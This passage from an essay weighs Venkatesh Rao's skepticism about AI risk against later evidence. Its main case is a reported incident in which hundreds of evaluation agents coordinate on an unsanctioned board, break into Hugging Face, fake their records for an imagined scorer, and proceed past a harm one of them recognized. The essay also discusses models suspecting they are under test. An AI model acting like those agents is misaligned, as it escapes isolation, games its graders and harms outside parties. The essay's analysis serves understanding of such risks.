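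ukc10014, who had worked in financial markets for 18 years, thought trading algorithms were the most relevant item on Rao's list. Even senior managers often can't see how a trading firm reaches its decisions. Contracts tie together firms around the world, so a failure in one can later cause trouble elsewhere. Traders have strong incentives to get around the rules and to maximize whatever determines their bonuses. When markets fail, as in 2008, the public bears much of the cost. ukc10014 expected widely deployed AI systems to be similarly opaque and connected, and possibly better at coordinating because they would resemble one another.

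The comparison is a good reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't show that AI is a new category of risk. The world recovered from 2008, at great cost, using central banks and regulators. Rao could accept everything ukc10014 says about markets and reply that this is what he meant by a hard problem.

A more serious difference is that developers might not get a second attempt at AGI. Engineers usually improve a technology by studying its failures and fixing the next version. ukc10014 thought developers might deploy the first badly misaligned AGI so widely that nobody could recover from the damage. ukc10014 admitted that nuclear weapons may also be an exception to the usual pattern.

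Rao answered that reactor meltdowns and chemical leaks have already taught engineers what they need. The critic who imagined an AI encrypting most of the world's hard disks found this absurd, because humanity survives a meltdown and can then change its reactor designs or close its reactors. The critic said that nobody could "just" write an incident report after losing nearly all the world's computers. The critic would rather face a hundred meltdowns at once, and regarded the encrypted disks as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

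Engineers can sometimes plan for a disaster before one happens, though. In 1979 the containment building at Three Mile Island held in most of the radioactive material from the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant. Its designers had planned for such an accident before one on that scale had happened in the United States. Rao could have used this example, which is the best argument for his view.

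The designers could do this because they understood what happens when a reactor core overheats. ukc10014 has argued elsewhere that engineers know why bridges collapse and why Chernobyl failed, but that nobody has a similar understanding of why AI models misbehave. Deception isn't entirely new to risk management, since security specialists deal with intelligent opponents and banks deal with dishonest employees. But a bank can assume a good deal about what its employees want and how many there are. Rao doesn't explain how risk-management methods would apply to a system whose makers can't check its goals.

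Both sides also compare AI to Covid-19. Rao cites the virus as an example of an ordinary risk, while ukc10014 cites it as one of a problem that is hard to understand, offers little chance to learn by trial and error, and requires cooperation between countries. Given how the pandemic went, the comparison probably hurts Rao's argument more than it helps.

The critic in the comments also complained that Rao's comparison with nuclear power assumed a regulator that didn't exist. Governments didn't recognize the danger, the critic said, and wouldn't stop a lab from releasing a destructive system to the public. The complaint was fair in 2022 but is now partly out of date. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's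 RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

These are familiar tools of risk management, which fits Rao's argument. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes cases where a model causes mass casualties or enormous damage by evading its developer's control, a danger that building codes don't have to address with bridges. The laws don't give companies a method for keeping control, and a company can publish a framework that proves inadequate. They also do little about the critic's fear that anyone with enough chips could cause a disaster, because their main duties fall on large developers.

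Rao argues for pacing the most advanced AI in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". He doesn't take "normal" to mean that AI companies should go as fast as they can.

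## The objection that language models proved him wrong

AI models can do far more now than in 2022, but whether this refutes Rao depends on which of his claims one tests. He said that models trained on internet data have no worldlike experience, and he concluded from this that such data couldn't fuel "super" agent-like behavior.

No achievement can settle the first claim, because a model might run a large company even if there were nothing it is like to be that model. The second claim is a prediction about behavior, so evidence can count against it. If the prediction fails, that would also undermine Rao's reasoning, because either the models have worldlike experience or capable agents don't need it.

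### Flowers and prime numbers

In 2022 ukc10014 proposed giving a text-trained model its owner's credit card to see whether it could send flowers to a bereaved family. Companies now sell AI agents, which plan and take actions over many steps, for errands like this. "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse..." (Fortune, December 2026) reported that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. On December 2, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

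An agent that fits that description could easily look up an address and pay a florist. This is a problem for Rao's idea that internet data is a junk-heap that isn't about anything, because a system needs to know a fair amount about death, manners and money to run the errand, and it learned most of this from text. But ukc10014 also wanted to know whether the model would stop at flowers or go on to commission a mausoleum, and we can't tell that from a list of what an agent can do.

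Ordering flowers isn't a "super" ability, either. Critics in 2022 also set a much harder challenge. They asked whether one program could prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that the best mathematicians in the world had failed to prove. A proof made with AI appeared in November 2026.

Rao could reply that mathematics is more like Go than like life, because a proof is either right or wrong. In *Text is All You Need* (2023), he already treated it as settled that computers beat people "anywhere we can keep score". The reply has some force, but mathematicians don't choose from a few hundred legal moves, as Go players do.

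The better evidence for Rao comes from messier work. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

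This is roughly the pattern Rao would expect, with machines far ahead where someone can check the answer and behind where nobody can. But they were being compared with specialist staff, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Systems that score 65 or 82 percent on a research group's real work are plainly doing something agent-like. Rao can still say that they aren't "super" at it, but he never said what would count as "super", and his argument also depends on the gap lasting.

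His argument also required that models not work out their own situation, since Cotra's and Ngo's scenarios depend on their doing so. In 2022 Cotra placed GPT-3 below mice in situational awareness. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This shows that the model has the idea of being under test and applies it to itself. It doesn't prove that Mythos can tell a test from real use, because a model that suspected a test everywhere would score just as well.

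### What Rao changed his mind about

Rao noticed early that text could do more than he had thought. He wrote "Text is All You Need" in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, was unsettling people with conversations that ranged from manipulative to paranoid. He hadn't yet tried it and was relying on other people's reports.

Rao defines personhood narrowly as the capacity "to see and be seen". Something is a person, in this sense, if another person can't help treating it as one and feels treated as one in return. He borrows the philosopher Martin Buber's distinction between relating to a "you" and relating to an "it". The volleyball that Tom Hanks's character talks to in *Cast Away* doesn't qualify, because he knows at some level that he is pretending. Sydney was a person in this sense to at least some users, who couldn't help pitying it.

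This surprised Rao. When the Google engineer Blake Lemoine believed a chatbot was sentient, Rao had thought he was an outlier or was playing an elaborate joke. Rao concluded that personhood doesn't require a body, consciousness or any experience of the physical world. In hindsight, he thought people should have realized this from acting. Agatha Christie wrote Poirot as a cartoonish detective, and David Suchet turned that text into a character so convincing that viewers forget the actor.

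Rao partly changed his position. In 2022 he argued that a word like "intelligence" has nothing to refer to unless there is an entity with experience behind it. He later said, almost in passing, that thinking is roughly equivalent to seeing and being seen, which means that a model trained on text can think. He didn't say that Sydney has subjective experience. But if thinking can happen without a body or consciousness, it's hard to see why planning couldn't, and planning is what his critics were worried about.

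Rao still held that what he calls being, which includes more than personhood, requires embodiment. He argues that language models can't doubt, because doubting requires awareness that your words might not match the world, and a system that has only words can't have that awareness. He points out that a grain of sand holds orders of magnitude more data than all the text online, and that people know vastly more than they can say. He found the chatbots' expressions of doubt unconvincing, comparing them to a color-blind person's clever descriptions of colors, and he blamed Sydney's confident paranoia on this inability to doubt.

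One reader called this the least convincing part of the essay. The reader agreed that the models of the time weren't aware of a mismatch between words and world, but said this was only because they weren't aware of anything. The reader thought it would be fairly easy to build models that convinced people they were full of doubt, but then wondered if it might be hard after all. Another reader thought that personhood also requires doing things in the world, and wasn't sure that the GPT models could plan well enough "just yet".

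Later evidence is mixed. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which looks a lot like too little doubt. But when a model reads a description of its circumstances and considers that the situation may be a test, it is allowing that the description may not match reality. Rao could reply that the model isn't *really* doubting, but then he would be talking about experience again, and his claim would no longer predict anything.

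None of this softened his view of AI safety. He wrote in a parenthesis that the alignment ideas favored on LessWrong were "not even wrong", and gave no reason.

### A defense that would cost him the ghosts

Rao has a better defense. Developers of today's agents first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to train it on tasks such as repairing a faulty program, in software that responds to its actions. This training is much closer to AlphaGo Zero's than to GPT-3's, and Rao had recommended structured experience as the promising route. He could therefore say that he was right about the junk-heap, and that agents got good when developers stopped relying on it.

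That might be partly true. It's hard to know how much of an agent's skill comes from each kind of training, but agents didn't learn about funeral flowers through trial and error on software repairs.

This defense weakens the rest of Rao's argument. He saw only one path to a real alignment problem, which he rated about as likely as ghosts, and structured experience was its first step. If such experience explains why agents work, companies have already started down that path and are making money on it. The later steps might still never happen, but the odds must be higher than when the first step looked far-fetched. Rao would then have to rely almost entirely on his other claim, that such a system would be a normal engineering risk.

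Rao doesn't appear to have made this defense. *A Camera, Not an Engine II* (Rao, 2026) returns to a different idea of his, from 2023, that generative AI is mainly an instrument for seeing what lies inside a model's compressed map of its data, rather than an engine for producing things. He thought this idea was "getting truer by the day". In "EA Safety", Rao says his differences with the rationalist world, the community around LessWrong, have gone "largely unlitigated" apart from some friendly trolling, though he now takes that world seriously because it has become too consequential to ignore.

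### The Hugging Face incident

Rao came closest to addressing the question in August 2026, after an accident involving the kind of system he had doubted. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

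Rao (2026) responded with "Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses", which he published on August 31 in a section of his newsletter labeled as AI-assisted, so some of the phrasing may be a model's. But on his newsletter's Contraptions page he says he stands behind his writing in the same way however he produced it, so it's fair to hold him to the argument.

In Rao's account, which draws on METR and OpenAI, the agents soon more or less worked out how to produce answers that would score. Then they read a paper about the test and inferred that a hidden scorer would check *how* each agent had got its answer. Agents that had seen an answer they shouldn't have began calling themselves "poisoned". They organized large projects to make their records look legitimate, and recruited one another for experiments that could ruin one agent's chances but inform the others. The hidden scorer didn't exist,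 or at least didn't work the way they expected.

An agent recognized that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorized harm. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a deadline, and the first took this for permission and carried on. This bears directly on the mausoleum question because the first agent crossed a limit it had correctly identified.

### Walter Mitty and the robot priest

Rao explains the episode with two old stories. In James Thurber's 1939 story "The Secret Life of Walter Mitty", a timid man drives past a hospital and immediately imagines himself as a great surgeon in an emergency. Rao uses the term "Mitty effect" for cases where a slight but real cue brings a familiar story to mind, and people then mistake what comes from the story for what comes from the evidence.

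The other story is Isaac Asimov's "Reason", from 1941. A robot called QT-1, which runs a solar power station, decides that humans can't have made it and founds a religion around the station's energy converter. It still runs the station perfectly, because serving its god happens to require exactly the right maintenance. Rao's QT effect is competent action guided by a badly false explanation, which then looks true because the action succeeds.

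The agents showed both. They built an elaborate theory of their predicament from a paragraph in a paper, and were capable enough to act on it before anything corrected them. Words like "collective" and "sacrifice" may have helped them divide up work without describing anything like human loyalty. To find out whether such language matters, Rao suggests changing what an agent writes to itself, holding everything else roughly fixed, and seeing whether it behaves differently.

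He thinks the human observers did the same thing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a civilization with its own Philip of Macedon. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the incident "straight up rationalist fiction, except it is real." Rao grants that many of Mowshowitz's comparisons are legitimate but complains that he fits everything into a theory he already had. Mowshowitz read the agents' cooperation as a sign of functional decision theory, which holds that an agent should choose as though it were choosing for every system that reasons the same way. Rao answers that habits of teamwork learned in training, or simple imitation, could produce the same behavior.

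He also objects that Mowshowitz partly excuses the agents' mistake about the scorer by saying that a well-designed test would have worked as they supposed. If correct beliefs and reasonable mistakes both count as evidence of the agents' cleverness, the theory can't be proved wrong. This is a good criticism, but it would be better if Rao acknowledged that the theory had led to predictions in advance. Researchers had warned for years that systems trained for a score would try to manipulate the scoring, and Rao had called their subject nonsense. Whether 700 agents cooperated out of decision theory or out of habit also makes little practical difference to Hugging Face.

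Rao also criticizes the skeptics, though he accepts the neuroscientist Anil Seth's objection that nobody has evidence for the agents' "frustration" or "excitement". He also sees a necessary corrective in the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf's argument that OpenAI put persistent agents with reduced safeguards into poorly isolated systems, and that words like "rogue" hide this. But he argues that even if the security holes were ordinary, not everything that came through them was. He notes that ants lay trails with simple chemicals, and that a trail is still more than a chemical spill. METR judged that the group reached some milestones that comparable agents would have been unlikely to reach alone.

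He therefore separates three kinds of autonomy:

- Goal autonomy, in which a system invents an ultimate aim of its own. Nobody has demonstrated this, he says.
- Planning autonomy, which "clearly occurred".
- Organizational autonomy, which seems to have occurred to a nontrivial degree.

The second item is very hard to reconcile with his 2022 prediction, and he doesn't mention the conflict. The first is less reassuring than it sounds. In Cotra's scenario, the model doesn't need a new purpose to mislead its judges, because misleading them earns it more reward. Agents that faked their records for an imaginary scorer look uncomfortably like that, although Rao would be right to warn that Mitty starts with this kind of resemblance.

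He proposes experiments in which the rival explanations predict different results. Researchers could tell agents that their peers are competitors, let them share data but not sentences, or vary whether they believe the others are copies of themselves. They could then measure how false beliefs spread and how much each agent gives up for the group. He thinks the cleanest test may be to fix all of OpenAI's security mistakes, give a large population of agents a safe place to leave messages, and set them hard, unrelated tasks. If they organize again, he would conclude that bad security explains how the agents escaped but not why they organized.

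These proposals are sensible, and an alignment researcher could have written them. None requires knowing what it is like to be an agent. Rao even tells analysts to separate what a system did from any claim about what it felt, which is close to what his critics told him in 2022.

METR had too much material to read, so it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were studying. METR worried that this had favored anecdotes that made the agents look more impressive. Rao lists the stages the story passed through on its way to the public, from agents to analyzing agents to human authors to commentators, but he leaves out his own AI-assisted essay, which is another stage.

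### AI panic as mercantilism

By October Rao had a new explanation for people's fear of AI. In *Cognitive Mercantilism*, Rao (2026) wrote that "AI panic is really a form of cognitive mercantilism." He had been reading Joyce Appleby's history of capitalism, *The Relentless Revolution*. In her account, rulers before capitalism thought of wealth as a fixed stock to capture and hoard. They distrusted the poor, cared about controlling supply rather than what ordinary people might want to buy, and assumed most people were fit only for farm work.

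Rao replaces "wealth" with "intelligence" and finds the same four beliefs today. Countries and companies hoard clever people like bullion. Experts think it's dangerous to let the masses have powerful tools. Hardly anyone sees ordinary people as a source of demand for intelligence, and many expect automation to leave billions of useless minds. But when farming stopped needing most of the population, the world didn't fill with useless mouths. Rao eats very well even though he can barely keep a houseplant alive, and he suggests that most people could likewise consume a great deal of intelligence without producing much.

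The weak point is how they would pay for it. Britons who wanted tea and Indian cottons had labor to sell, and Rao reports that they raised their working year from about 250 days to 300. Rao can buy food without growing it because people pay him for something else, and the fear about AI is that people may have less and less left to sell.

Thornhill (2026), in *التقدم المتواصل للرأسمالية المعرفية*, the Arabic version of a *Financial Times* column, found the theory attractive but open to several challenges. AI is usually expected to concentrate wealth and power in a few companies, and the American stock market has never been so highly valued or so concentrated. He cites a Pew survey in which 40 percent of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next two decades and 16 percent a positive one. But 49 percent already use chatbots, and young companies are using AI to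 grow faster and more cheaply than their predecessors. Thornhill thinks much depends on whether people invent new kinds of organization that combine human and machine abilities.

These are arguments about money and status. Rao's point about experts who distrust the masses touches on safety, since it applies to anyone who wants to keep the strongest models from the public. But all four of his parallels concern what people do to other people. None of them fits the fear that machines will get around their operators, and Rao had written about such a case eight weeks earlier.
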